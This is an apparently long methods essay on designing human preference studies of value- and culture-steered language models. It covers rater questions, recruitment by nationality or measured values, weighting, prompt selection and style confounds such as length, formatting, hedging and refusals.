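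In the job pair, such a response might say that applying for promotion would be shameful and that a good employee never puts himself forward. Keiko may know nobody who thinks this. If asked whether the response is more typical of Japan than a confident application, she could still say yes because it resembles the image of the self-effacing Japanese employee. The model may have learned that image from the same films, jokes and newspaper articles that she did. In that case, her vote compares the model's stereotype with her own, and neither comes from a survey of Japanese employees.

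Wording can contribute too. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* asked participants to rate the personality of a hypothetical speaker who used the words and expressions most characteristic of either Canadian or American tweets. The researchers then compared the differences between the two speakers with the differences between the Canadian and American national stereotypes. The correlation across 30 personality scales was 0.85, so typical vocabulary was enough to make people imagine the typical national character. A steered response could gain votes in the same way, by sounding local while giving the same advice as the baseline. The WhatsApp group that one Indian rater liked may have been a cue of this kind.

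This could do a lot of harm when people misjudge gender norms. Suppose most people in a less gender-equal country support women's right to work outside the home, but many think their compatriots oppose it. A woman asks a model whether to take a job against her husband's wishes. The steered model tells her to stay at home, and raters choose this response as more typical. Developers who followed the result would release a model more conservative than the people it is supposed to represent, and its advice might strengthen the mistaken belief that led raters to choose it.

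Agarwal and colleagues ask whether a model that endorses unequal rights to jobs, because a country's survey answers do, is faithfully representing that country or reproducing harmful bias. They also warn that a model risks stereotyping users if it defaults to their country's average, and risks flattening real differences between cultures if it ignores national tendencies. They don't say where representation ends and stereotyping begins, and a vote on typicality can't settle that question.

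A follow-up question would catch some of these cases. After choosing, raters can say whether the response they picked expresses the country's values too weakly, about right or too strongly. If a steered model wins 70 percent of the votes but raters mark half of those votes "too strongly", the preference share alone would not show the problem. The question would still miss cases where raters believe the stereotype, because they will not think that the response exaggerates.

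### Asking one thing at a time

Even a well-chosen question fails if the researcher combines it with others. In *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) gathered about 23,000 descriptions of cultural practices from TikTok and Reddit comments. They trained models on the TikTok portion and asked them for advice on situations where local customs mattered, such as how a generous American visitor should handle tipping in Japan. Two annotators compared answers from two models at a time without knowing which model had written each answer.

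The main text describes the annotators' task as choosing the more culturally aware answer, but according to the appendix, they were looking for "better cultural awareness, readability, and relevance" to the question. Annotators had to combine these three criteria into one choice, with no stated rule for deciding between a more culturally aware answer and a more readable one.

On that combined criterion, one tuned version of Mixtral, an open model, beat the original in 36 percent of comparisons and tied in 49 percent. Another beat GPT-4 in 46 percent and tied in 38 percent. But Shi and colleagues observed that their tuned models wrote shorter and more direct answers, while GPT-4 often produced long, generic lists. Some of those wins could therefore be due to readability, and the published figures don't show how many.

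In one of their examples, a backpacker asks how to enjoy European dairy products safely and without waste. GPT-4 lists ten tips, one of which is to stay hydrated. The tuned model gives a shorter answer that recommends French cheese shops and Parmigiano Reggiano, but also Prosciutto di Parma, which is ham. An annotator might reject the tuned model's answer because of the ham, or might choose it because it names local products or because it is easier to read. A vote for that answer would not show which of the last two reasons the annotator had.

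The annotators agreed closely on the first 50 pairs, which both of them judged, with a kappa of 0.87 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). This shows that they applied the combined criterion in much the same way, but not that cultural awareness decided their choices, because two people who dislike long lists would also agree.

*CultureBank* concerns knowledge of customs more than values, but researchers could easily make the same mistake in a values study. If they ask "Which response is more helpful and better reflects Japanese values?", a rater who finds A more helpful and B more reflective of Japanese values has no correct answer. Researchers can avoid this by asking about values first, then asking separate questions about which response is clearer and which better addresses the prompt. They can then report how often the steered response won on values when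 the same rater found the two equally clear. Because values affect judgments of quality, this figure is a check on the main result and shouldn't replace it.

### Matching the question to the claim

Researchers should write down the claim they want to make before they write the question. They should then choose a question that raters would answer differently if the claim were false, and recruit raters who can answer it.

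| Claim | Question | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Users like the steered answers more | Preference | The model's intended users |
| People with certain values see those values in the answers | Own values | People whose questionnaire scores match the target profile |
| People in a country regard the answers as typical of it | Country typicality | People from that country, of varied age, sex, region and education |
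| The answers fit a written profile better than the baseline's do | Profile match | Anyone who understands the profile's terms |
| Steering strengthened one value and left others alone | Value-expression rating, for several values | Readers who have learned the definitions |

The table omits the claim that a model's answers reflect what the people of a country value, because a suitable question is not enough to support it. Researchers could put the own-values question to a nationally representative sample, which is expensive. They could also take a profile from a representative survey and ask a smaller group which response fits it better. This smaller group doesn't need to represent the country, but the result will be only as accurate as the survey and the written profile that researchers derive from it.

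## Defining and recruiting the value group

A study of steering toward traditional values needs raters who hold those values. Researchers can use a proxy for these values when recruiting, such as nationality, residence, political party or religion. They can also measure values directly by giving candidates a questionnaire before the task and selecting raters by their scores.

Proxies such as nationality are easy to recruit by, because recruitment platforms already store these details about their members. Nationality defines the group directly if the claim is about a whole country, but it is a proxy if the claim is about people with a particular value profile. Suppose a developer steers a model toward high tradition and security, and tests it in a country whose survey average is close to that profile. Many people there will have other priorities, and the result will include their votes.

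### How a proxy dilutes the group

Imagine that 60 percent of a country's raters hold the target values. Asked which response better fits their own values, they choose the steered response 75 percent of the time. The other 40 percent of raters choose it 35 percent of the time. The country's preference share is then

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.45 + 0.14 = 0.59

A study that recruits by nationality would report 59 percent, which looks like a weak result, while one that recruits only people who hold the values would report 75 percent for the same model.

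The dilution depends on how common the values are in the group researchers recruit from. If they recruited from a political party in which 80 percent of members held the values, the same two rates would mean that 67 percent of choices favored the steered response. In a country where only 30 percent of people held them, the share would be 47 percent, and the steered response would lose overall even though people who held the values chose it three times out of four.

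A reader cannot work out the 75 and 35 percent from the 59 percent alone. Every rater might have chosen the steered response 59 percent of the time, whatever their values, because it was slightly better written. Telling these cases apart requires measuring each rater's values.

Dilution mainly affects the own-values and preference questions, because someone who rejects a value can still recognise it as typical of her country.

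### How much people in one country differ

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* provides the best evidence on how well nationality predicts what people want from a model. Zhang and colleagues ran its 15,000-person study before collecting the Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race.

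The study used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "What are some productivity hacks?" Each came with four responses of two or three sentences, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked three of them by hand, one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between the two. The fourth was a default, written without any instruction about values. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one response to each.

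Seventy percent of the response sets varied along one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Zhang and colleagues scored a choice as 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's choices. These averages spread into all four quadrants of the map in every country.

The five distributions also looked very similar. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but they did not do so here. The paper suggests this is because the survey asks about matters such as God, abortion and national pride, while the prompts were about travel, writing and other everyday tasks. For prompts like these, knowing that a rater is Indian rather than French helps little in predicting which response she will choose. Nationality probably predicts choices better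 on prompts about religion or family, because countries differ in their survey answers on those subjects.

The spread within countries is harder to interpret because each person's score rests on few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts would have concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if they were equally common. Zhang and colleagues also excluded every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61 percent of the time. That leaves a typical American with about three choices per dimension. With so few choices, people who chose at random would also scatter across the map, so some of the spread is noise. The similarity between countries is less affected because each distribution includes 3,000 people.

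The default response was popular everywhere, but much more so in some countries than in others.

| | United States | Italy | France | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the default response | 61% | 53% | 51% | 45% | 35% |

Zhang and colleagues excluded choices of the default option because it usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave participants two options on that side and only one on the other. When they included these choices, scores shifted toward self-expression, but a significant portion of people in every country still scored on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

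Excluding the default makes the options fairer but introduces a different bias. Participants who wanted a secular answer may have chosen the default, and those choices were excluded, while choices of the religious answer were kept. The exclusion also removes any difference in values that contributed to the gap between 61 percent in the United States and 35 percent in India, so the countries may differ more than the main analysis suggests.

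The default response here is like the unsteered baseline in a steering study. People in the United States seem to favor it more than people in India do, so equal preference for steered responses in both countries would not mean that steering had worked equally well.

People in the same political group may share values more closely than people in the same nation, but many people don't belong to a political group. Zhang and colleagues asked the paid annotators who later built their dataset to place themselves on a scale from left to right. In Italy, 49 percent either declined or said they didn't think of themselves in this way, as did 42 percent in France, 37 percent in India and 26 percent in the United States. Recruiting by political orientation leaves these people out.

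### Recruiting by measured values

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, avoided proxies by having all their raters fill in the 21-item PVQ. The 681 raters, recruited through Prolific, also rated how similar each of a set of responses was to their own thoughts, using the PVQ's six-point scale. For each response, Han and colleagues then correlated these ratings with the raters' value scores. A response counts as traditional if people who score higher on tradition tend to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts.

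The result of this test often differs from the value a text seems to express. Han and colleagues applied the test to samples from two older datasets, ValueNet, which crowdworkers labelled with values, and FULCRA, whose labels came from an LLM. Only 5 percent of the ValueNet texts and 10 percent of the FULCRA texts matched their labels. The researchers also had GPT-4o write responses aimed at particular values, and only 11.25 percent matched the intended value. Prompted steering methods work in much the same way, so this result suggests that an answer can sound traditional without appealing especially to traditional people.

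The labels could be right despite these low rates. If a response clearly expresses kindness and appeals to almost everyone, its ratings will hardly vary with people's benevolence scores. An average of only 46 people also rated each response in the final dataset, enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 four times out of five but not to detect weaker ones reliably. With 520 responses and ten values, there were 5,200 correlations to test, and more than 200 would pass the threshold by chance alone. Han and colleagues found 549, so the dataset contains real links between values and ratings, but any single link could be due to chance.

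Han and colleagues put the questionnaire after the rating task. A rater who has just answered questions about how much tradition matters to her may start looking for tradition in the responses. Researchers who want to select raters by score need the scores first, so they can run the questionnaire as a separate study a week or two earlier and invite back the people they need. This costs more. To recruit from the most traditional third of candidates, they have to pay about three people to fill in the questionnaire for every rater they keep, and some of those they invite won't return.

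Researchers can invite back only people who fit the target profile, or equal numbers of people who fit it and people who don't. Inviting only those who fit gives the most judgments from the target group for the money. Inviting both groups lets researchers check whether raters' values were related to their choices. If traditional and untraditional raters both choose the response steered toward tradition 75 percent of the time, they probably prefer it for some other reason.

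Selecting people by score doesn't remove dilution completely. The short PVQ measures tradition with only two items, so some people score high because they misread a portrait or answered carelessly. The selected group will therefore be less traditional on average than its scores suggest. Using the 57-item version reduces this error, and so does repeating the two tradition items on the day of the task.

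### Where the raters come from

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the whole population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. The large value surveys similarly aim for nationally representative samples. Trained interviewers question people face to face, typically at least 1,200 per country. This is expensive because the interviewers have to reach particular people instead of accepting volunteers.

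A quota panel is cheaper. A company such as YouGov keeps a large pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and invites them until the sample matches the country's proportions of men, women, age groups and so on. The sample may still differ from the country in other ways, because everyone in it has internet access and chose to sign up.

Religious surveys in Britain show how badly a panel can mislead. In 2025, the Bible Society, a Christian charity, used a YouGov survey to report an apparent revival in church attendance, especially among younger people. The British Social Attitudes survey, which samples at random, showed no sign of one. According to Pew Research Center, 8 percent of 18- to 34-year-olds in that survey were Christian churchgoers in 2018, and 6 percent were in 2024. The Bible Society retracted its report in March 2026. NatCen's *No revival in sight* explains that YouGov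 had found apparently fraudulent responses in the data. The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* quotes the charity as saying that YouGov's checks for respondents outside the UK, repeat entries and inattentive answers had not worked properly in the 2024 survey.

YouGov also recruited Zhang and colleagues' 15,000 participants. The fault affected a different survey, but a sample can meet every quota and still include people who lied about who they were.

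Recruiting through crowd platforms takes even less time and effort, because members pick studies from a list and can finish a small one within hours. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers about collecting written data this way and found that Prolific (53 percent) and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (47 percent) were the most common platforms.

Recruitment platforms cover countries unevenly, so Agarwal and colleagues had no raters from Malaysia or Zimbabwe. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that Prolific had too few Chinese participants to balance the sample by education. *SCOOTER* (2025), which tested people's perception of manipulated images, also found few Asian citizens among its Prolific participants. Platforms therefore have the fewest raters for many of the countries whose values models are most likely to miss.

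Researchers can recruit without a platform. For *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 people from five African communities, including the Luo of western Kenya and the Hausa of northern Nigeria, to judge AI-generated illustrated stories. They found them through local collaborators and community networks, and a platform would not have reached most of them. Each participant identified with the community, had lived in its region and regularly used its language. They trained for a week on 20 practice stories before judging 40 each. With about four people per community, all recruited through contacts, the researchers can explain why a story seems wrong to a Luo reader but cannot estimate how many Luo readers would agree.

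### Who is missing from a convenience sample

Even a well-funded project can end up with a skewed group. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling company, which paid them between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. They gave the company targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the annotators it recruited still missed those targets by a wide margin. They then recruited a second wave from the missing groups, and selected a subset in each country that was close to its targets on age, gender and ethnicity.

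| Indian annotators | All (1,192) | Balanced subset (775) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 69% | 54% |
| Aged 18–34 | 74% | 67% |
| Aged 55 or over | 4% | 6% |
| Completed post-secondary education or went further | 82% | 74% |

The balanced subset is still young because the targets described people who use generative AI, not the Indian population. It is also highly educated because the researchers could not balance it on education. They warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

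In their study, people over 55 struggled with the annotation software and often needed help by video call. The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but those who accepted and finished were a different mix. Every annotator also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and quality checkers read the written explanations in English. In India, France, Italy and Brazil, that requirement alone excludes much of the population. People who know English may also have more education and contact with foreign media, which may go together with different values.

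Platform members also differ from ordinary users in experience and incentives. *Pushback in a Haystack* points out that many Prolific participants regularly evaluate AI outputs for money and have an incentive to be attentive. They may notice a difference in values that someone asking a chatbot for advice would miss.

Pay affects who takes part. Agarwal and colleagues paid a flat $8 an hour, which is a good wage in some countries and below the legal minimum in others. A single rate can therefore attract professionals in one country and mainly students in another, in which case comparing the two countries would partly mean comparing professionals with students.

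### Nationality, residence and language

Requiring raters to be both Indian nationals and residents of India excludes people who are not typical choices for a study of Indian values. A filter for nationality alone would admit an Indian citizen who has lived in London for fifteen years, and a filter for residence alone would admit a German engineer on a two-year posting in Bangalore. Researchers can require both on Prolific, which records country of birth, residence and nationality separately, as *SCOOTER* documents. Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the raters in *CultureScore*, a test of generated videos, as native residents of the ten countries concerned.

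The three records don't always differ much, and in *SCOOTER*'s own sample they did not differ significantly. But the problem is likely to be worst for countries where few of a platform's members live, because most of its members with that nationality may live abroad.

Diaspora raters are the right group for a model that serves emigrants, and they may notice what is distinctive about their country because they can compare it with another. But their picture of the country may be dated, and people who emigrate often differ in their values from those who stay. If researchers need diaspora raters to have enough participants, they should ask how long ago each one left and report the group's preference share separately.

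Researchers who recruit within a country must still choose which language to use. In the YouGov study, professional translators put the prompts and responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Indian participants could choose between Hindi and English, and half chose each. An English-only study in India would reach only people who are comfortable reading English. Ochieng and colleagues generated their Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa stories in English, because people in those regions widely use it for formal writing.

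The safest approach is to translate a fixed pair of responses into each language. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English, so generating new responses in each language would change the values being tested as well as the wording.

### Careless, dishonest and automated answers

Attention checks catch people who click without reading. The Community Alignment annotators first completed ten training tasks. About 9 percent of training tasks were attention checks, in which only one of four responses was relevant to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 people for repeated quality problems.

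The same test is weaker with response pairs, because someone who clicks at random passes it half the time. Using three tests reduces this to one time in eight. Han and colleagues combined attention checks with other filters, such as completion time and patterns in the answers, and admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 98 percent in earlier Prolific studies.

None of this stops an attentive person from lying about where they live. The researcher Leib Litman describes a global industry in which people share advice on getting into paid surveys and trade Mechanical Turk accounts, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Many suspected bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English. In a country study, such raters would be guessing about a place they may never have seen.

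False claims of membership do the most damage when the group is rare. Suppose researchers want to recruit young British churchgoers, who make up 6 percent of their age group, and screen 1,000 people of that age. About 60 will qualify. If 5 percent of the other 940 falsely claim to be churchgoers to get the work, 47 of the 107 raters, or about 44 percent, will not be churchgoers. Researchers can reduce the incentive to lie by asking about religion among many other questions, without revealing which answer leads to the paid task.

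Participants may also use a language model to write their answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) summarises a study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero in which about a third of Prolific participants in summer 2024 used LLMs to answer open-ended questions. These answers were more uniform and more positive, and obscured differences between groups.

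Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected LLM use in under 10 percent of survey participants on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. They surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. When they asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and their results may not hold in other countries.

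These figures count written answers, but participants in a preference study mostly click to choose a response. A participant who asks a chatbot to write her explanation may still have made the choice herself. But she can also have the chatbot choose, and it will pass an ordinary attention check. An LLM that picks the more "Brazilian" response is acting as an LLM judge, and the study would record its stereotype of Brazil as a Brazilian's opinion.

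Researchers disagree about how soon software will complete whole surveys by itself. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys like a human and evaded detection. None of Xu and Malkin's participants used a browser agent, but these tools were not yet widely available, and the ones Xu and Malkin tried often identified themselves as AI. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger. One member of that team works for Prolific, which has an interest in their conclusion, and another used to advise the company. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers an analysis with similar ties that found no such infiltration yet. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called the analysis rigorous but saw coordinated fraud by humans as a broader problem.

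For now, a sensible precaution is to ask raters to explain a few of their choices in their own words, tell them not to use AI, and record keystrokes with their consent. Xu and Malkin recommend similar measures. The explanations also help show whether a rater knows the country.

### What weighting can repair

If a sample has too many men, researchers can count each man's judgments less and each woman's more. The weight for a group is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are men, but men make up half the population. Each man gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each woman gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. If men choose the steered response 70 percent of the time and women 50 percent, the overall share choosing it is 66 percent before weighting and 60 percent after.

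Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 20 women. The usual formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each rater's weight. Here it gives 64, so the weighted estimate from 100 raters is only as precise as one from a balanced sample of 64.

Weighting can't produce an estimate for a group with no raters, such as Indians aged 60 or older in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Weighting also relies on the women in the sample choosing as other women in the country would. If the 20 women are all graduates who speak English, weighting gives that narrower group more influence. Fraudulent raters also receive weights, which are large if they claim to belong to a rare group. For the country-typicality question, weighting doesn't correct a stereotype that men and women of all ages share.

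Researchers who have measured raters' values can weight by those too. Suppose 30 percent of a platform's raters hold the target values, while a representative survey puts the national figure at 60 percent. The raw preference share in the earlier example would be 47 percent, and weighting the two groups to their national proportions restores it to 59 percent. This works if people with the target values make similar choices whether or not they belong to the platform, which is a milder assumption than supposing that the platform's members have the same mix of values as the country.

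### Which population a result describes

| Sample | Population it supports a claim about |
|---|---|
| Probability sample | The country's adults, if few of those selected refuse |
| Quota panel | Members of online panels in that country, and other adults only if they resemble panel members of the same age, sex, education and region |
| Crowd platform, filtered by nationality and residence | The platform's members who live in their own country |
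| Crowd platform, filtered by nationality alone | A mixture of residents and emigrants in unknown proportions |
| People found through community networks | Those people, whose reasons may be informative about the community |
| People selected by questionnaire scores | People with those scores in whichever pool the researchers screened |

The last row can be combined with any of the others. If researchers give the PVQ to a probability sample and keep the most traditional third, they can make a claim about the country's traditional adults. If they recruit on Prolific instead, their claim is about traditional Prolific members, who have all chosen to do paid online work and may differ from traditional people who never would.

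## Choosing prompts and preparing response pairs

A preference share depends on both the prompts and the raters. Researchers can draw prompts at random from a benchmark, take them from real users, or pick prompts where they expect the steered model and the baseline to differ most.

Results from a random sample of prompts apply to the whole benchmark, so they are only as useful as the benchmark. For example, a random sample of the LLM-GLOBE prompts mostly shows how a model responds to dilemmas that GPT-4 generated.

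Real requests are closer to how people use a model, but many have little to do with values. In the preference dataset PRISM, participants could choose any subject for some conversations but had to discuss their values or a controversial topic in others. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 3,103 open conversations, 2,447 about values and 2,428 about controversial topics. A steering study could give people in the target country similar instructions, then show their prompts to other raters.

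### Selecting prompts for difference

The reason to select prompts is that most of them may show raters no difference in values. A steered and an unsteered model will convert cups to grams in the same way, and a rater who has to choose can only guess or go by style. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) ranked prompts by how far two models' answers diverged. The top fifth produced 54 percent fewer ties than a random selection. A study that selects prompts therefore gets more judgments that are informative about values for the same money.

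But the result then describes the selected prompts. Let f be the proportion of the benchmark that raters saw, s₁ the preference share on those prompts and s₂ the share they would have given on the rest. The share over the whole benchmark is

S = f · s₁ + (1 − f) · s₂

Agarwal and colleagues used the 36 prompts out of 900 with the largest gap in automated scores, so f is 0.04, and their raters chose the tuned model 66 percent of the time. If raters would have split evenly on the other 864 prompts, the overall share is

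0.04 × 0.66 + 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.506

The 50.6 percent figure is a lower bounding case, not an estimate. It assumes that tuning made no visible difference on any of the 864 prompts raters didn't see, which is unlikely because the differences between the two models wouldn't disappear after the first 36 prompts. If raters preferred the tuned model 55 percent of the time on the unseen prompts, the overall figure would be 55.4 percent. It would fall below 50.6 percent only if they preferred the untuned model on those prompts.

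Researchers can replace the assumption with data by adding a random sample of the remaining prompts. Suppose raters judge the 36 selected prompts and 36 random ones from the other 864, and choose the steered model 66 percent of the time on the selected prompts and 53 percent on the random ones. Weighted by the number of prompts each group represents, the overall share is 53.5 percent. The 66 percent shows that raters recognise the values where the models diverge, and the 53.5 percent estimates how often they would choose the steered model across the whole benchmark.

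Ranking prompts by the size of the gap is neutral between the models, but ranking them by how far the steered answer moved toward the target would favour the steered model, because raters would never see its failures. Large gaps can also come from the LLM judge misreading an answer or from one odd answer. Generating new answers after selecting the prompts removes the odd ones. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) compares several ways of selecting items by automated metrics, including one that chooses dissimilar items. Without such a rule, most of the selected prompts could come from a single value dimension.

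In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) steered a model to rewrite Reddit posts in another author's style. They showed raters the 70 shortest of their 3,600 test items to save reading time, so their human evaluation results apply to short texts.

### What else can decide a vote

Ratings by ordinary users in the PRISM dataset give an idea of how much style matters. Participants rated up to four answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100, and Chen and colleagues related 29,347 of these ratings to features of the text. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, and one with more lists and headings scored 1.93 points higher. The ratings date from late 2023, and the typical answer in the dataset had only 57 words.

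*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used newer data from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The paper analysed about 127,000 votes and estimated how each feature related to an answer's odds of winning, holding the other features and the models' identities constant. The last column below converts these odds into vote shares, starting from an even split.

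| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds of winning | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Each effect is small, but together they can be substantial. A steered model that exceeded its baseline by one standard deviation in each of vocabulary variety, bold text and length would multiply its odds of winning a vote by 1.168 × 1.110 × 1.083 = 1.40. It would win about 58 percent of votes even if the two models' values were the same. Brazilian raters preferred PLURAL's model to the untuned one at the same rate.

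This calculation probably overstates the danger. Neither dataset shows that style caused the votes, since a longer answer may also be more complete. Users in both datasets were also judging answers in general, while a question about values directs raters' attention to the values expressed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds only a modest relationship between length and preference, although most pairs in its data barely differed in length. But the possible bias is as large as some of the effects that steering studies report, and most of it is easy to remove.

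Researchers can control length by giving both models the same word limit, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and then checking that the steered answer is longer about as often as it is shorter. A limit alone doesn't ensure this, because one model may stop at 60 words and the other at 95. *JudgmentBench* (2026) controlled length more strictly, regenerating answers to within 2 percent of a requested word count so that returning raters could judge pairs again with the lengths reversed.

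Formatting can raise or lower ratings. Bold text and lists were associated with higher ratings in PRISM and more votes on Compar:IA. But Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, report that raters who score writing quality tend to penalize lists and headings as defects. They told their raters neither to reward nor to penalize formatting. Removing the markup from both answers is safer because it doesn't depend on raters following that instruction.

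**Fluency.** Adding a steering vector too strongly garbles the text. One of Tran and colleagues' steered rewrites has a footballer "SIGNIN A EXTENR" where the source had him signing an extension. In their tests, similarity in meaning to the source fell from 0.76 at a steering strength of 0.5 to 0.30 at 0.9. Researchers should choose the strength on separate prompts, where they can discard settings that damage the prose. Once the study's answers exist, they shouldn't remove garbled ones from the steered side only, because a method that garbles one answer in ten would then be judged only on the other nine.

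**Confidence.** *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), who are not the VALUEFLOW team. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in a model's answer and less willing to act on it, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect. In a collaborative task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges to a model's mistaken turns cut acceptance from 59 to 34 percent. Neither experiment measured preference between two answers, and in PRISM, phrases of caution were almost unrelated to ratings. A reasonable control is to ask both models for a decision and a short explanation, as Agarwal and colleagues' neutral prompt did, and to count the hedges in each response.

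In PRISM, answers scored 2.14 points lower for each standard deviation increase in refusal or "as an AI" language, though *Preference learning in shades of gray* does not find refusals to be a strong factor. Refusal rates vary by language and model. On medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent of the time overall and 2 percent in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall. If either model refuses a prompt, researchers can drop that prompt for both and report how many times each model refused. The counts are needed because the remaining pairs will not show whether a steering method has the fault of making a model refuse more often.

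**Open mention of the target.** Raters may vote for an answer that begins "As we say in Japan" just because it names the country. Tran and colleagues found a similar problem in style transfer. A model simply told to imitate an author got high automatic scores for style by copying the author's words, and they set those scores aside. In a value study, researchers can instruct both models not to name the country or the value, then search the answers for the country's name, its adjective and the words of the profile. A search will miss subtler cues, such as the WhatsApp group in the family-reunion answer. A reader from the country can mark these before the study, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

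Some of these features can also express values. Assertiveness is one of the GLOBE dimensions, so a model steered toward a less assertive country may hedge more because the steering worked. A model steered toward courtesy may write longer answers because polite phrasing adds words. Making both models sound equally sure or write equally briefly would then remove part of the effect. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing a ranking with and without adjustment for style, since they can't tell whether the adjusted ranking measures quality better. A steering study can similarly include some pairs in their original form alongside the matched ones.

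### Asking about the target and about everything else

Tran and colleagues' study is a good model for judging the target trait separately from the rest of the answer. Raters first saw a sample of the target author's writing and two rewrites of a post, and chose the rewrite that better matched the author's style. They could also tick aspects that influenced their choice, such as tone or vocabulary. They then saw the original post and chose the rewrite that better preserved its meaning. For both questions, the options were candidate A, candidate B, tie and neither.

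The two questions detect different failures. A rewrite can sound exactly like the target author but lose the point of the post. Similarly, a value-steered answer can be full of respect for tradition but never tell the baker's daughter what to do about the job. A separate question about how well each response addresses the prompt would detect this.

A rater should choose "tie" if both answers seem typical of Japan and "neither" if both seem foreign. "Neither" lets Keiko reject both a caricature and a bland alternative. If raters were forced to pick one answer, they would have to guess in either case.

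Tran and colleagues collected three judgments on each of the 70 items. Raters preferred the steered rewrite in 114 judgments and the rewrite from TinyStyler (a model trained for style transfer) in 71, and the other 25 were ties. The steered method won 61.6 percent of the judgments that weren't ties (95 percent confidence interval 53.3 to 69.7 percent). The counts add up to 210, so either nobody chose "neither" or the paper counts those answers as ties. The paper reports no result for the question about meaning, so it's unclear whether the steered rewrites lost content in matching the style. TinyStyler's rewrites were also 4.4 times as long as the source on average over this benchmark, so some raters may have rejected them for their padding. Selecting the shortest items probably reduced that problem.

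Xenos and colleagues had 23 raters score responses one at a time. They steered a model toward concepts such as fishing or dog training, and took 296 responses from their own method, three other steering methods and the unsteered model. Raters scored each response from 0 to 2 on each of three screens. The first screen showed only the response, and raters scored its fluency. The second added the user's request, and they scored how related the response was to it. The third added the concept, and they scored its presence in the response. Raters couldn't return to an earlier screen.

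On fluency and relevance, 35 to 65 percent of the comparisons between Xenos and colleagues' method and another method were ties. These ties come from comparing separate scores. Different people always gave the two scores, because no rater saw two responses to the same request. The scale also had only three points, and 77 percent of responses got the top mark for fluency. Many of these ties may therefore hide differences that a rater would notice with both responses side by side. Researchers who want to show that steering did not harm fluency should ask raters to compare responses directly on fluency or use a longer scale.

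One of their instructions would be wrong for most value studies. Raters had to ignore whether the concept belonged in the response, so a recipe that digressed into dog training could still get full marks. This makes sense for measuring the strength of a concept, and it would suit ratings of value expression. But if raters were asked how typical a response is of a country, they would have to overlook the forced insertions that make it untypical.

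### Blinding, order and repeated answers

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and preferably not that one of the models has been steered. In both studies of steered text, the researchers hid the method from raters. Hiding the model's name may not be enough when each rater sees many pairs. If the steered model begins every answer by mentioning family, a rater may work out after four pairs which answer the researchers want her to choose. Giving each rater fewer pairs helps, as does adding a few filler pairs from other models. The people who check pairs for refusals or country names should also be blind, because they decide what stays in the study.

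Researchers should randomise which answer appears first for each rater and prompt. Position may have little effect. On Compar:IA, the answer labelled A won 49.94 percent of votes, which is indistinguishable from half. But raters paid by the task may behave differently from visitors to a website, and randomising is easy. Researchers should also vary the order of the prompts so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones.

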